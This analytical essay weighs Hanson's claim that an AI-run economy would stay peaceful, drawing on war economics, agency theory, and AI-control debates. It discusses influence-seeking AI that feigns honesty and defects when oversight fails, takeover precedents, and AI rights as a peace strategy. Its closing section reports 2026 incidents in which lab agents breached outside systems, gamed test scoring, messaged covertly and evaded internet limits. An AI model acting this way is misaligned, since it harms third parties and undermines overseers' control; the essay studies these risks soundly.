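The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI 2026) puts world military spending in 2025 at 2,887 billion dollars, which is 352 dollars per person and 2.5 percent of world output. That share was the highest since 2009, according to Arab News' *Global military spending rises 2.9 percent despite US decline over Ukraine freeze* (2026). In the contest model with m equal to 1, military spending is 2.5 percent of output when about 5 percent of output is open to capture. So the present world looks much more like Hanson's premise than like a free-for-all.

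The share of output a country spends on its military can change quickly. Ukraine's rose from 3.7 percent in 2016 to 40 percent in 2025, while Russia's rose from 5.4 to 7.5 percent. Ukraine's spending rose because Russia invaded and put much more of what Ukrainians owned at stake, not because Ukraine's factories and farms had become less productive relative to its weapons.

Military budgets also leave out most of the damage. Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025), in *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets*, collect estimates of the rest:

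| Kind of conflict | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Conflict of all kinds, average over many countries and thirty years | 8% of consumption |
| The same, in many low-income countries | About half of consumption |
| Civil war, over the ten years after it starts | 20% of output |
| Mafia expansion in two regions of southern Italy | 16% of output per person |
| Terrorism in the Basque region of Spain | About 10% of output per person |

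These figures overlap and come from different methods, so adding them up would be wrong. By comparison, estimates of what the United States loses because income taxes discourage work run from 0.5 to about 2.5 percent of output, and economists have studied that loss in far more detail.

The Uppsala Conflict Data Program recorded roughly 160,000 deaths from war and other organized violence in 2024, about one in every 400 deaths worldwide.

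Theft is harder to measure because many victims don't report it. People reported 16.6 billion dollars of losses from internet crime to the FBI in 2024, which is less than 0.1 percent of US output and should be treated as a minimum. Preventing and punishing crime also costs money. Skaperdas and Vaidya note that California budgeted 14.75 billion dollars for prisons and rehabilitation in 2023–24, about 65 percent of what it spent on higher education.

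All of these numbers come from fairly ordinary years, and a yearly average is a poor measure of a rare and enormous danger. A nuclear war would cost more than centuries of military budgets, and those budgets have been low in recent decades partly because people fear such a war.

How peaceful an economy seems also depends on whether wars are counted per year or per doubling of output. Suppose a country now has a major war once every 75 years, in which time its output doubles five times. If wars sped up along with growth, as Hanson thinks they could, and output doubled monthly, the country would have a major war every five months. The number of wars per doubling would be the same as before, but a person would live through about 72 major wars in thirty years.

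### More to fight over, and less to lose

The contest model treats all output alike, but people fight most over things that are easy to seize and hold. Skaperdas and Vaidya describe a country where two groups grow "butter" with secure labor and pump oil from land that either group might capture. If the world price of oil doubles, each group spends twice as much on weapons, because the land is worth twice as much. Over some range of prices, the extra weapons cost the country more than it gains from exporting oil. Something like this happened in Colombia between 1998 and 2005, when oil prices rose by 137 percent and paramilitary attacks increased by an additional 14 percent in the average oil-producing town.

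In an economy run by software, chips, power plants and the land under them would be the equivalent of oil. A data center is worth far more than a field of the same size and can't be moved out of an invader's way. Unlike an oil well, it is easy to sabotage and needs constant spare parts and skilled maintenance, so an army that captured one might get little use out of it. An economy that depends on many suppliers in many countries is harder to seize than one that depends on a mine.

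Low wages, like valuable land, encourage theft and fighting. Both activities take a lot of labor, so people do more of them when honest work pays badly. Skaperdas and Vaidya report a model by Ernesto and Pedro Dal Bó in which a boom in an industry that uses much capital and little labor can increase theft and leave society worse off. An economy in which software does most jobs would be an extreme case of such a boom. A household that has lost its wages has more reason to respect property if it owns shares.

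The remedy in these models is to pay people. In work by Herschel Grossman, owners of capital do better if they accept a tax that tops up workers' wages, because they then lose less to theft. Land reform can help landowners for the same reason. Transfers to households without savings would therefore relieve poverty and, if the program doesn't cost too much to run, also lower κ. But owners have this reason to pay only while poor people could do real damage, and they would lose it if robots guarded everything worth stealing.

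### When a fast shift breaks the peace

The discussion so far has assumed that both sides know how strong they are and would be. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when both sides could avoid the losses of war by agreeing beforehand to the division it would probably produce. He found two good answers. States may hide how strong they are to bargain better, or they may be unable to trust each other to keep an agreement.

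The trust problem is worst when power shifts quickly. Suppose two states divide an income of 1 a year, and each values next year's income 10 percent less than this year's. Income of 1 a year forever is then worth 10 today. State A has a 40 percent chance of winning a war fought this year, but an 80 percent chance from next year on. War would cost each side 1.

1. If B attacks now, it expects 60 percent of 10, minus the cost of 1, which is 5.
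2. If B waits, the most A can give it this year is the entire income, 1.
3. From next year, A is strong enough to demand 90 percent of the income, and B would accept because fighting would then bring it no more. The remaining 10 percent is worth 0.9 to B today.
4. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1.9, and B attacks.

Both states would prefer a deal in which B gets 55 percent every year. That would be worth 5.5 to B and 4.5 to A, which expects only 3 from war. But next year A could tear up the agreement, and B knows it. Fearon gives the general condition for war as

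δ × p2 − p1 > c × (1 − δ)^2

Here p1 and p2 are A's chances of winning before and after the shift, c is B's cost of war, and δ (delta) is the weight given to next year's income, 0.9 in the example. If A's chance of winning rose by 2 points a year for twenty years instead of 40 points in one year, the war wouldn't happen, because A could give B enough each year to keep the peace.

B attacks to avoid the peace terms it would have to accept later, even if it expects never to be invaded. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who thought every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war.

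Fast growth makes large shifts in power much easier. If two equal countries both start doubling their output every month, but one starts three months earlier, it will have eight times the other's output by the time the other starts. If both spend the same share on weapons and m is 1, its chance of winning rises from 50 to 89 percent. A country whose economy grows 5 points a year faster than its rival's would need more than forty years to get that far ahead. This doesn't require any single project to overtake the world, and the innovations behind the growth could come from thousands of firms.

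Hanson could answer that diplomacy would speed up too. If governments renegotiated treaties every few days, power would shift no more between rounds than it does now. That may be true once software does most of the negotiating, but it doesn't fit a period when elected leaders, parliaments and generals still have to agree. The early months of fast growth, when some countries have started and others haven't, look most dangerous.

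Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* reports an argument by Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro that a state won't try to shift the balance of power if its rival can see the investment and attack before it pays off. Preventive war therefore requires some uncertainty about what the other side is building. Data centers are large and easy to see from above, but better training methods and unreleased models are easier to hide, and companies already keep both secret. Outside inspectors could reduce that uncertainty, though they might also show a worried rival that it has good reason to attack.

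Secrecy also makes bargaining harder. Before the war of 1904, Japan couldn't convince Russia of how good Japanese forces were, and explaining its plans would have helped Russia defeat them. A state with a very capable military AI would be in the same position. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both of Fearon's explanations to states racing toward superintelligence and concludes that the risk of preemptive war is significant, mainly because of the trust problem.

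A big advantage from striking first makes agreement harder still. No peace is stable if attacking first rather than second raises a state's chance of winning by more than both sides' combined costs of war, measured as a share of what is at stake. If each side would win 70 percent of the time by striking first and 30 percent by striking second, the gain is 40 points. Peace can then hold if war costs each side 25 percent of what is at stake, but not if it costs each 15 percent. Fearon doubts that this advantage has often caused a war by itself, since European states lived with much the same weapons for years before July 1914. But robots that fight in place of soldiers would lower the costs of war for whoever starts it, and in this model lower costs leave less room for a bargain.

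### Property rights for AI systems

If the software has aims of its own, Hanson's scenario also requires peace between people and software. The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein proposed a way to achieve this in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). They argue that people and AI systems with different goals would by default be in something like Fearon's trap. People would want to switch off or retrain a system whose goals they disliked, and the system would want to stop them first. Each would fear the other's attack even if both preferred peace.

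One proposed solution is to let AI systems own property, make contracts and sue. A promise to treat an AI system well is easy to break, but if people and AI systems can trade, both sides benefit regularly and either would lose all future trade by attacking. Contracts start small, so neither side has to trust the other with much at first.

Contest models offer some support for the idea that an AI system has a reason to keep the peace once it has savings that a war would destroy. A system that owns nothing is the extreme case of the poorer side in Garfinkel and Syropoulos' model, since it would lose nothing in a war and could gain a share of everything.

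Salib and Goldstein also rely on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose an AI system can write a contract in one minute and inspect a basement in ten, while a person needs a day to write the contract and an hour to inspect the basement. The system gains by paying the person to inspect basements, because it can write ten contracts in the time each inspection would take it.

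Yudkowsky attacked this use of comparative advantage in a 2024 essay, *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. The principle shows that trading is better than not trading, but not that it is better than taking what the other side has. Horses could still do some useful work after tractors arrived, but farmers found better uses for the land that fed the horses.

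A simple comparison brings out what the two sides disagree about. Leave out the cost of war, and suppose an AI system earns g a year by trading with people, could earn v a year from the resources they own, and would succeed in taking them with probability p. It prefers to trade if

g > p × v

If an AI system gains 1 a year from trade, would gain 10 a year by seizing people's resources, and has a 5 percent chance of winning, trade is worth twice as much as attack. If its chance of winning rises to 50 percent, attack is worth five times as much as trade. Progress in AI makes attack more attractive, because systems get better at winning and need people less. Salib and Goldstein's proposal would therefore work best early on. It might give people time to build stronger protection, but rights that seemed to be in everyone's interest in one decade could seem to help the systems and harm people in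 the next. Ownership would also help the systems accumulate resources that make them harder to resist.

The proposal could still work if there were many AI systems that also needed protection from one another. A system that stole from people would then threaten the rules that protected its own property. The outcome would depend on whether the systems could rob people without weakening those rules.

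### Conquest by many industrial powers

Hanson uses the Industrial Revolution as a model of dispersed growth, so it is the best historical test of his premise. Belgium was one of the countries that soon copied British industry. Its king then took the Congo, where his agents forced people at gunpoint to collect rubber.

In *The Tools of Empire* (1981), the historian Daniel Headrick described how industry made such conquests possible. Steamboats carried troops up rivers, quinine protected them from malaria, and fast-firing rifles and machine guns let small forces defeat much larger ones. Europeans controlled about 35 percent of the world's land in 1800 and 84 percent in 1914. At Omdurman in 1898, a British and Egyptian army killed around 11,000 Sudanese and lost fewer than 50 men.

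No single inventor, firm or country had a monopoly on these tools. Steam engines and quinine were useful mainly in peacetime, and most of the wealth of industrial Europe came from production at home. By Hanson's definition, the period could pass as mostly peaceful, at least before 1914. For people in the Congo or Sudan it was a catastrophe, because the technology had spread widely among their conquerors but not to them. Japan, by contrast, began copying Western industry and weapons after 1868, kept its independence and soon had colonies of its own.

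Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, examined older cases in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020). Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with about 500 soldiers, Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor with 168, and Afonso de Albuquerque seized major ports around the Indian Ocean with a few ships and perhaps a thousand men at a time. None had a modern army or could have beaten the whole region in open battle. Kokotajlo concluded that a group with a moderate advantage in technology and experience can take over a much larger society.

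Smallpox killed huge numbers of people in the Americas, which partly explains the conquests there, but disease doesn't explain Afonso's victories. Local allies explain even more. Tens of thousands of Tlaxcalans fought beside Cortés because they hated the Aztecs, so the conquest of Mexico looks more like a civil war in which outsiders ended up in charge than a takeover by 500 men. AI systems with aims of their own could also find people willing to help them against other people.

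These cases show that Hanson's premise can be true for the world on average even when it is false for a group that falls behind. In his scenario, humans grow and adapt more slowly than any other group.

### Whether AI helps attack or defense

Whether production stays more important than theft depends partly on whether AI makes attacking easier than defending. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) that the advantage can shift as both sides invest more, in some cases helping attackers at first and defenders later. For example, a few soldiers can't guard a long border, so an invader who adds a few soldiers can get through the gaps. Once both armies are large enough to cover the whole border, the gaps disappear.

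Software flaws may follow the same pattern. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender search independently with equally good tools. The attacker can use only the flaws it has found that the defender hasn't fixed.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if the defender fixes all it finds | Usable flaws if it fixes 80 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 9 | 9 |
| 50 percent | 25 | 30 |
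| 90 percent | 9 | 25 |
| 99 percent | 1 | 21 |

In the middle column, AI tools make software less safe until each side finds half the flaws, and safer after that. In the last column, the danger barely falls, because safety then depends on how quickly people install repairs rather than how well anyone searches for flaws. Hospitals, water companies and owners of old equipment are often slow to install them. New code also brings new flaws, so a company whose AI writes software faster than it checks it could stay near the point of greatest danger indefinitely.

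Tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute have shown AI systems quickly getting better at attacking simulated computer networks, and AI laboratories' own agents broke into outside systems in 2026. This is good evidence that attackers are becoming more capable. It is weaker evidence that they are gaining an advantage over defenders, because a simulated network usually doesn't have a defender with equally good AI. A fairer test would give both sides the same model and measure how often the attacker still gets in, and how that changes with each new generation of models.

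The balance could also differ between kinds of weapon. Defenders can copy a software repair to a billion devices overnight, but they can't protect a billion people from a new disease that quickly. More investment might therefore make computers safe while leaving people exposed to disease. Hanson's premise holds only if defense keeps up in every field where an attack could spread across the world.

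## Whether people keep their property and control

In an economy where software does nearly all the work, people would depend on it to manage what they own. They could lose their property to that software without a war or any one system becoming far more powerful than the rest. Hanson accepts that software will sometimes get out of control, but he expects the damage to fall mainly on the people who relied on it.

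### Why Hanson expects local losses

In *An Outside View of AI Control*, Hanson compares future software with two things people have long experience controlling: physical devices and social organizations. A device usually has a narrow task, and its owner worries that it will do the task badly or that an enemy will take it over. A failure can hurt the people using it, such as the passengers in an elevator. An organization often has a broad task and can drift from its purpose even if no enemy takes it over. A charity, for example, may look as useful as ever while spending more and more of its money on keeping itself going. Its donors and members lose the most from this, so they have a reason to look for better ways to control it.

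Hanson expects most software failures to resemble device failures, because most software in his scenario does narrow tasks. The exceptions are systems that handle broad meta-tasks, which he expects owners to watch more closely. Even when those systems fail, he thinks the losses would fall mainly on people connected with the failing organization. Customers who let an AI choose their dates may have bad dates, investors may lose money in a firm that lets AI make its main decisions, and citizens who let AI direct the police may end up in jail or suffer more crime.

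Hanson also expects people to learn from these failures. Somebody a thousand years ago could have thought hard about how to control a complex company, but would have learned little of use. People found most of the methods that work by watching real companies go wrong, and they still had time to fix the problems. He admits that early design choices become hard to change, but he thinks people will make the change anyway if control matters enough.

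Failures are corrected most reliably when the people who could prevent them also bear the losses. Suppose a safeguard costs 3 million dollars and would prevent an expected loss of 10 million. A company that would bear the whole loss buys the safeguard. But if 8 million of the loss would fall on strangers who can't sue, the safeguard saves the company only 2 million, so the company doesn't buy it. Even a small failure can therefore go uncorrected if it mostly harms people other than those who could prevent it.

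People also have to be able to leave. A citizen with bad police can't leave as easily as an investor can sell shares in a badly run firm, because another country has to take her in. Hanson concedes a related point, that coordination has slowly become more global, so "local" losses get larger over time. He calls this a modest reason for concern.

### Living under the same law

Software would need protection from other software, and Hanson expects it to keep using some form of law, property rights, constitutions, chains of command and perhaps even democracy, because these methods work and are already well established. People who share them would get some protection as a side effect, since a court that punishes programs for stealing from each other could also punish them for stealing from people.

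He had made the argument in 2009. In a passage quoted in Foresight Institute's *Prefer Law To Values*, he compares living among vastly more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they mostly need neighbors who obey the law and respect their savings. If the robots used the same law to keep the peace with people as they used among themselves, people could live well on their "retirement income". He therefore cared more about the robots' law than about their values.

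Many retirees live safely among younger people who could easily rob them, partly because the young have parents and expect to grow old themselves, which gives them a personal interest in keeping pensions safe. Software will never become a human retiree, so it would not have the same reason to protect people's savings. A law can also work well for one group while excluding another. Before the American Civil War, Southern courts treated enslaved people as property, yet the contracts they enforced between slave owners kept their value.

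People are safer when it is harder to write a rule that harms only them. If a pension fund and a software-run company own the same class of shares, canceling the fund's shares would alarm every other shareholder. A state pension lacks this protection because only people receive it.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that the law would hold. He thinks Hanson assumes too readily that legal and social incentives would still restrain AI systems once they had most of the hard power. He also thinks Hanson too quickly infers that AI systems trained to fit into the human economy would have values like ours.

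A commenter on Carlsmith's essay, replying on Hanson's behalf, argued that AI systems have no particular reason to side with one another against people. By comparison, the commenter said, clever people could probably defeat everyone else if they united, but they don't think of themselves as a group, and their interests differ. Another commenter answered that if nobody had managed to give the systems reliable aims, the result for people might be the same even if the systems didn't unite. Both can be right, since people caught between armies that are fighting each other may still lose everything.

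### Getting what people can measure

In *What failure looks like*, Paul Christiano (2019) described a failure that fits most of Hanson's assumptions. He expected many systems, used throughout the economy, to go wrong together, first slowly and then perhaps suddenly. He thought the usual picture of one malicious system suddenly defeating humanity was probably wrong.

The slow part begins with measurement. Developers can train a system to persuade a voter by trying thousands of messages and counting the votes. They can't train it in the same way to help him work out which candidate would bring about the society he wants, because nobody can count that. AI would make people much better at reaching goals they can measure quickly, and less so at everything else. Christiano described where this could end for several institutions:

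| Who relies on AI | What the AI improves | How it might eventually do so |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Profit | Manipulating customers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft |
| Investors | Their sense that their money has an effect | Advisers who manipulate them into believing it |
| Police | Complaints and reported feelings of safety | Hiding failures and suppressing complaints |
| Legislators | The appearance of solving problems | Making real problems harder to see |

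At first people notice when a measure is flawed and choose a better one. As the systems get more complicated, people can no longer work out better measures themselves, so they leave this to AI, which again pursues something easy to measure. Meanwhile people really do get richer. Some sense that something is wrong, but everyone may never agree on it at the same time, and a country that slows down falls behind its rivals.

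The past two centuries give some reason to doubt this, because life has mostly improved while firms and governments have relied on more measures and pursued them harder. But people did the measuring and saw the results for themselves. A parent could notice that a school with excellent exam scores had taught her child nothing, and she could complain to someone who could change it.

The second part of Christiano's account concerns systems that try to gain influence. Training tests a huge number of ways to behave and keeps those that score well. A system that sought influence would score well too, because systems that score well get put to use. Christiano did not know how often training would produce such systems. One reason to expect them often is that influence is useful for many different goals. But developers change a working system a little at a time, so it might learn to do roughly what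 they want before it is capable enough to benefit from pretending.

AI systems that only seem honest would be hard to remove. If people give more power to systems that seem honest, they reward the appearance of honesty. Inspectors have to understand a system better than it understands them, so people would eventually have to automate the inspection, and the automated inspectors could have the same fault.

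While people can still punish misbehavior, an influence-seeking system does best by being useful. This changes if a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack weakens their ability to punish it. Suppose there are a hundred such systems and people can shut down ten rogue ones at a time. Normally, a system that breaks the rules alone gets shut down, so they all behave. If a disaster makes fifteen fail at once, people can't shut them all down, and the other 85 have a reason to break the rules too. A bank run spreads in a similar way. In the classic case, described in *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026), a sound bank fails because its customers expect it to.

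Christiano calls this a correlated automation failure. He adds that people could lose control much less dramatically, for example when military leaders give an order and find that their automated forces do not carry it out.

This is a serious problem for Hanson's belief that people would learn from failures as they happened. People would learn little from years of good behavior about what the systems would do once they could no longer be stopped. And if people promptly fixed every small failure, they might see no medium-sized failures before one they couldn't recover from. But the argument depends on many influence-seeking systems getting through training, which Christiano found very plausible but did not demonstrate.

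### What economists know about agents

Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that Christiano's fear didn't fit what economists have learned about agents, people paid to act for someone else. Suppose a landlord's agent, his property manager, has a roof repaired for 800 dollars and bills him for 1,000. The 200 dollars she keeps is an agency rent, which she can collect because he doesn't know the real price. If she also replaces a working boiler, he loses more money and she gains nothing.

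Hanson thinks it plausible that such losses grow roughly in proportion to the value of the work. If AI systems did work worth twice as much, people would lose about twice as much and still gain overall. In a note added to his 2017 post, he accepted that larger organizations lose a larger percentage, but said the extra loss was mostly waste and comfortable jobs rather than wealth that someone accumulated.

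An owner can gain even if the percentage rises a lot. The table follows an owner whose agents become steadily more productive and more wasteful. The last column also assumes that the agents control the owner's estate, which is worth twenty times a year's output, and that each year there is a 2 percent chance they take all of it for good.

| Agents' yearly output | Share lost to agency costs | Owner's yearly gain | Expected gain if the agents might take the estate |
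|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 90 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 30% | 700 | 300 |
| 10,000 | 60% | 4,000 | 0 |
| 100,000 | 80% | 20,000 | −20,000 |

In the third column, the owner gets richer even though the agents waste or keep four fifths of what they produce. In the last column, the same agents eventually make the owner poorer, even though the chance of theft never rises. If better courts cut that chance to half a percent, the bottom figure in that column becomes a gain of 10,000. The owner's outcome depends mostly on whether an agent can take more than its own work produces, and whether anyone can make it return the excess.

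According to Hanson, agents are harder to manage when they can hide more of what they know and do, when results depend more on luck, when each agent is harder to replace, and when agents can easily coordinate. He didn't include greater intelligence. He pointed out that economists' models usually assume agents reason perfectly, yet the losses in those models are still modest. He asked readers to imagine a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who needs people to manage the estate. He thought it wasn't obvious that the child would do worse by choosing abler managers, and he suspected the child would do better.

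In 2020, Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson examined whether this research applies to AI. Christiano told them that his account didn't imply enormous agency rents. He expected ordinary rents that accumulate until AI systems have more influence over the future than people do. The worst losses come later, when the systems use that influence. Economists' models of agents don't cover that stage, because they leave out what an agent does with its savings.

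Even small rents could have this effect in a fast economy. Suppose people get 98 percent of the growth on their own wealth, AI systems keep the other 2 percent and all the growth on what they already own, and both reinvest everything. Each time the economy doubles, people's share of total wealth falls by 1 percent, and it reaches half after 69 doublings. That would take more than a thousand years at the present pace, but less than six years if the economy doubled every month. People would still be far richer by then than when they started, as Hanson expects.

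Carlier and Davidson also found the research hard to apply to AI. After an extensive search, they found only two papers in which the principal (the person who hires) reasons less well than the agent. The models' results change when their assumptions change slightly, and the models usually assume that courts enforce every contract. Most also assume that the principal knows everything the agent could do. But people fear that very capable AI will find an action nobody thought of, as in Stuart Russell's example of a machine that makes the oceans less acidic with a reaction that uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the air.

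Hanson answered that real principals are often unaware of what their agents can do, and that economists would already have noticed if this regularly led to disaster. He said he was claiming only that people who think AI is radically different should have to argue for it. That is reasonable, but the lack of models with a weak principal is a poor reason to assume that such principals do well. One point in Hanson's favor is that an owner can copy a good AI agent and make the copies compete, which should keep their rents down.

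The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong answered the example of the rich child with historical cases of child kings. In 1483, the twelve-year-old Edward V of England had his uncle Richard as his protector. Richard took the throne, and Edward disappeared and probably died soon afterward. A chief administrator deposed Athitayawong, the ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya in what is now Thailand, 36 days into his reign. Armstrong argued that economists mostly study agents who work under strong institutions, and that agents sometimes take everything when nobody can punish them.

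These cases don't show how often advisers deposed child rulers, and nobody in the exchange had counted. Armstrong noted that advisers deposed plenty of adult rulers too. A reader of his reply pointed out that if this happened just as often, it would be some evidence that a wider gap in ability between ruler and adviser doesn't make things worse. But the cases do show why Hanson's child does well today. A trustee who robs a young heir faces courts and police far stronger than he is, whereas Richard had little to fear from any court in England.

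Modern institutions may also have trouble with AI agents. In *Governing AI Agents*, the law professor Noam Kolt (2026) considers a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within months. The instruction doesn't specify which methods the agent may use, what it has to report or whether it may hire other agents. Pay, monitoring and punishment keep human agents honest, but Kolt thinks they might not work well on AI agents that make decisions people can't interpret and act very fast and on a very large scale. This would matter even if AI agents were no greedier than people.

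### When institutions no longer need people

Institutions can fail people even if every AI agent does exactly what its employer wants. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that governments, companies and cultures have served people partly because they needed people. A state needed workers to tax and soldiers to fight. A government that gets most of its revenue from the wages of ten million people soon runs short of money if it lets them become sick or angry. If that revenue came from ten computing companies instead, the government would only need to keep those companies happy, and it could police everyone else with machines.

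Culture could change in a similar way. A movement that left its followers poor or dead used to lose workers and fighters to healthier movements. Once software does the work, such a movement can keep spreading. In Jedlička's summary, Kulveit and colleagues expect institutions to slowly stop serving human interests, and people to be unable to reverse the change. They say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to stop it, and that getting each AI system to follow its designer's intentions would not be enough.

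Some countries already get much of their income from oil, which takes few workers to produce. Their governments can ignore their citizens, and many do. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and it puts much of the revenue into a fund for future generations. Institutions can therefore outlast the need that produced them, at least for some decades, if they are strong when the new income begins.

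The most detailed reply, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, questions whether people as a whole would lose power. AI systems don't earn wages by default, so all income would go to owners of capital, who are human. If the systems did earn wages, owners could make so many copies that competition would push wages down to the cost of running them, or governments could tax most of that income. People would also still decide what culture to buy. On this view, humans would keep power, but it would be concentrated in a few of them.

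According to the reply, it is also hard to see how the few dozen people in charge of the leading governments and AI companies could lose control if their systems told them the truth, because they would see the danger and are few enough to reach an agreement. If developers have solved the technical problem of giving AI the right aims, the reply's guess is that all humans losing power is about a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from AI with the wrong aims.

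This convincingly answers the claim that everybody loses, but it gives little reassurance to a household without capital. If ten people own nearly everything and need nothing from an unemployed driver, she is about as exposed as she would be if indifferent software were in control.

Competition might still weaken the people at the top. In an economy that doubles every month, a company that stops for a month to make sure its systems obey it will stay half the size of a rival that started out equal. If it instead gives up 5 percent of its growth every month to keep people in charge, it will be less than a quarter of its rival's size after five years. Whether people can stay in control therefore depends largely on whether doing so slows growth once or continually. Owners could reduce the continuing loss by letting software make the daily decisions and keeping only the right to decide how to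 use the wealth.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* describes how owners might gradually give up even that right. Companies might do better with systems that don't fully represent their owners, and owners might come to accept this because it is profitable. They would buy assistants that flatter them and play down distant risks. People who insist on honest systems would start fewer AI companies, so their share of the economy would shrink.

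Voters could intervene before that. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which defends a proposal for AI-run companies, answers the same worry by arguing that humans would keep the power to vote, choose representatives and regulate AI. It adds that taxes might distort the behavior of AI less than that of people, since a machine may not value leisure. But Kulveit and colleagues expect voting to lose its influence. Voters could end up like the British king, who decides very little of what the government does in his name. The king lives extremely well, though, and losing control in this way would still leave people with the comfortable retirement Hanson describes.

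Jedlička objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment include only the feedback that makes things worse and leave out people who notice and fight back. People who expect to lose their livelihoods may organize, strike or vote for a ban long before the machines are ready. He argues that some of the most serious disruption may come from the expectation of advanced AI, not only from the AI itself. Resistance would be most effective early, while employers still need workers. It would also make the change less peaceful, which supports neither Kulveit and colleagues' forecast nor Hanson's.

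### People in a faster economy

Hanson himself points to a danger that gets worse with growth. If upheavals keep pace with the economy, people who still live at human speed face more risk in each year of their lives. Let r be the chance of losing one's property in the course of one doubling of the economy, D the doubling time and T the number of years a person needs to keep the property. Then

chance of keeping it = (1 − r)^(T ÷ D)

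The table sets r at 2 percent and T at 50 years.

| Doubling time | Doublings in 50 years | Chance of keeping the property |
|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 3.3 | 93% |
| 1 year | 50 | 36% |
| 1 month | 600 | under 0.001% |

Software that thinks 180 times faster than a person would experience the bottom row's world much as we experience the top row's. For people to be as safe as in the top row, each doubling would have to be 180 times safer. Some risks, such as earthquakes, don't depend on economic growth. An owner can spread her property over many places, but an upheaval in the law would affect all of it at once.

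Slow courts would make this worse. Suppose a program steals part of a pension fund and invests it in the wider economy. A year later, when the money has grown about 4,000-fold, a judge orders the program to return the original sum. The program keeps nearly all the money. A human judge could prevent this by awarding the growth as well, but only if the program still has it and someone can find it.

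Hanson's remedy is for people to find allies that run at the faster speed. Brain emulations would be natural allies, but his scenario rules them out, so the allies would have to be software. He expects people to control this software mainly by copying the methods that advanced systems develop for controlling each other, with some extra lessons for the human case.

A software guardian is itself an agent, so the owner has to keep control of it too. Using several would help if their failures were independent. Suppose each of three guardians has a 1 percent chance of turning against the owner, and any theft needs the approval of two. The chance of losing everything is then about 0.03 percent. If all three are copies of the same model and fail together, the chance is still 1 percent. People who rely on software guardians would therefore need a market with several quite different ones, which is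 another reason the concentration of AI development matters.

### When laboratories' agents entered other organizations' systems

Several incidents in 2026 provide a first test of whether failures to control AI stay local. Between July 11 and 13, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. OpenAI found on July 20 that its agents had probably been responsible, and moved to contain them. The *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) gives OpenAI's account.

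At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed breaches of its own. Anadolu Agency (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that three of the company's models had entered the systems of three real organizations during wrongly configured tests dating back to April. The Associated Press (2026) later reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* that OpenAI's agents had also probed US government websites over the summer.

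| Whose agents | Whom they affected | Who responded, and how |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's, in July | Hugging Face | Hugging Face disclosed the attack. OpenAI contained the agents and later paused some training for two weeks. METR and Redwood Research published reports. |
| Anthropic's, from April | Three organizations; harmful software from one model ran on 15 systems | Anthropic disclosed the breaches, stopped external hacking tests and paused riskier training for several weeks. |
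| OpenAI's, over the summer | US government websites | OpenAI disclosed the probing and paused training of its latest models. |

The attack damaged only a few organizations, and the rest of the economy carried on. It evidently didn't ruin Hugging Face, since Nvidia confirmed in early September that it was buying the company for almost 13 billion dollars.

But Hugging Face and the three other organizations weren't the victims Hanson expected, because they had not hired these agents or agreed to the tests. The laboratories made the decisions about safeguards, while outsiders suffered the harm. Hanson could reply that he makes an exception for weapons, and that hacking is close to a weapon. That exception may be large, because a model that is good at writing software is usually also good at finding its flaws. A fairly narrow assignment also didn't stop the agents at Hugging Face from acting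 more broadly.

METR concluded that those agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test scored them. This looks more like pursuing a measure, the first part of Christiano's account, than like planning to gain lasting influence. METR also found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been unable to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Hanson himself lists easy coordination among the things that make agents harder to manage. All the agents belonged to one company and were taking part in one evaluation, so the incident is weak evidence about whether rival companies' systems would cooperate. But it suggests that an owner can't count on many copies of a system to police one another's behavior.

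The laboratories responded to what they saw, as Hanson would expect, and made some sacrifices to do so. In September, Senator Josh Hawley also opened an investigation into the breach at Hugging Face. But the first repairs didn't end the problem. Anthropic disclosed a fourth hacking incident in September, and later that month an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got around the limits on its internet access.

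Response time would matter much more in Hanson's economy. Anthropic disclosed its earliest breach more than three months after it happened. If output doubled every month, the economy would have grown about tenfold in that time. In 2026, people ran every organization that responded, and they could stop the agents by switching off the computers the agents were running on.
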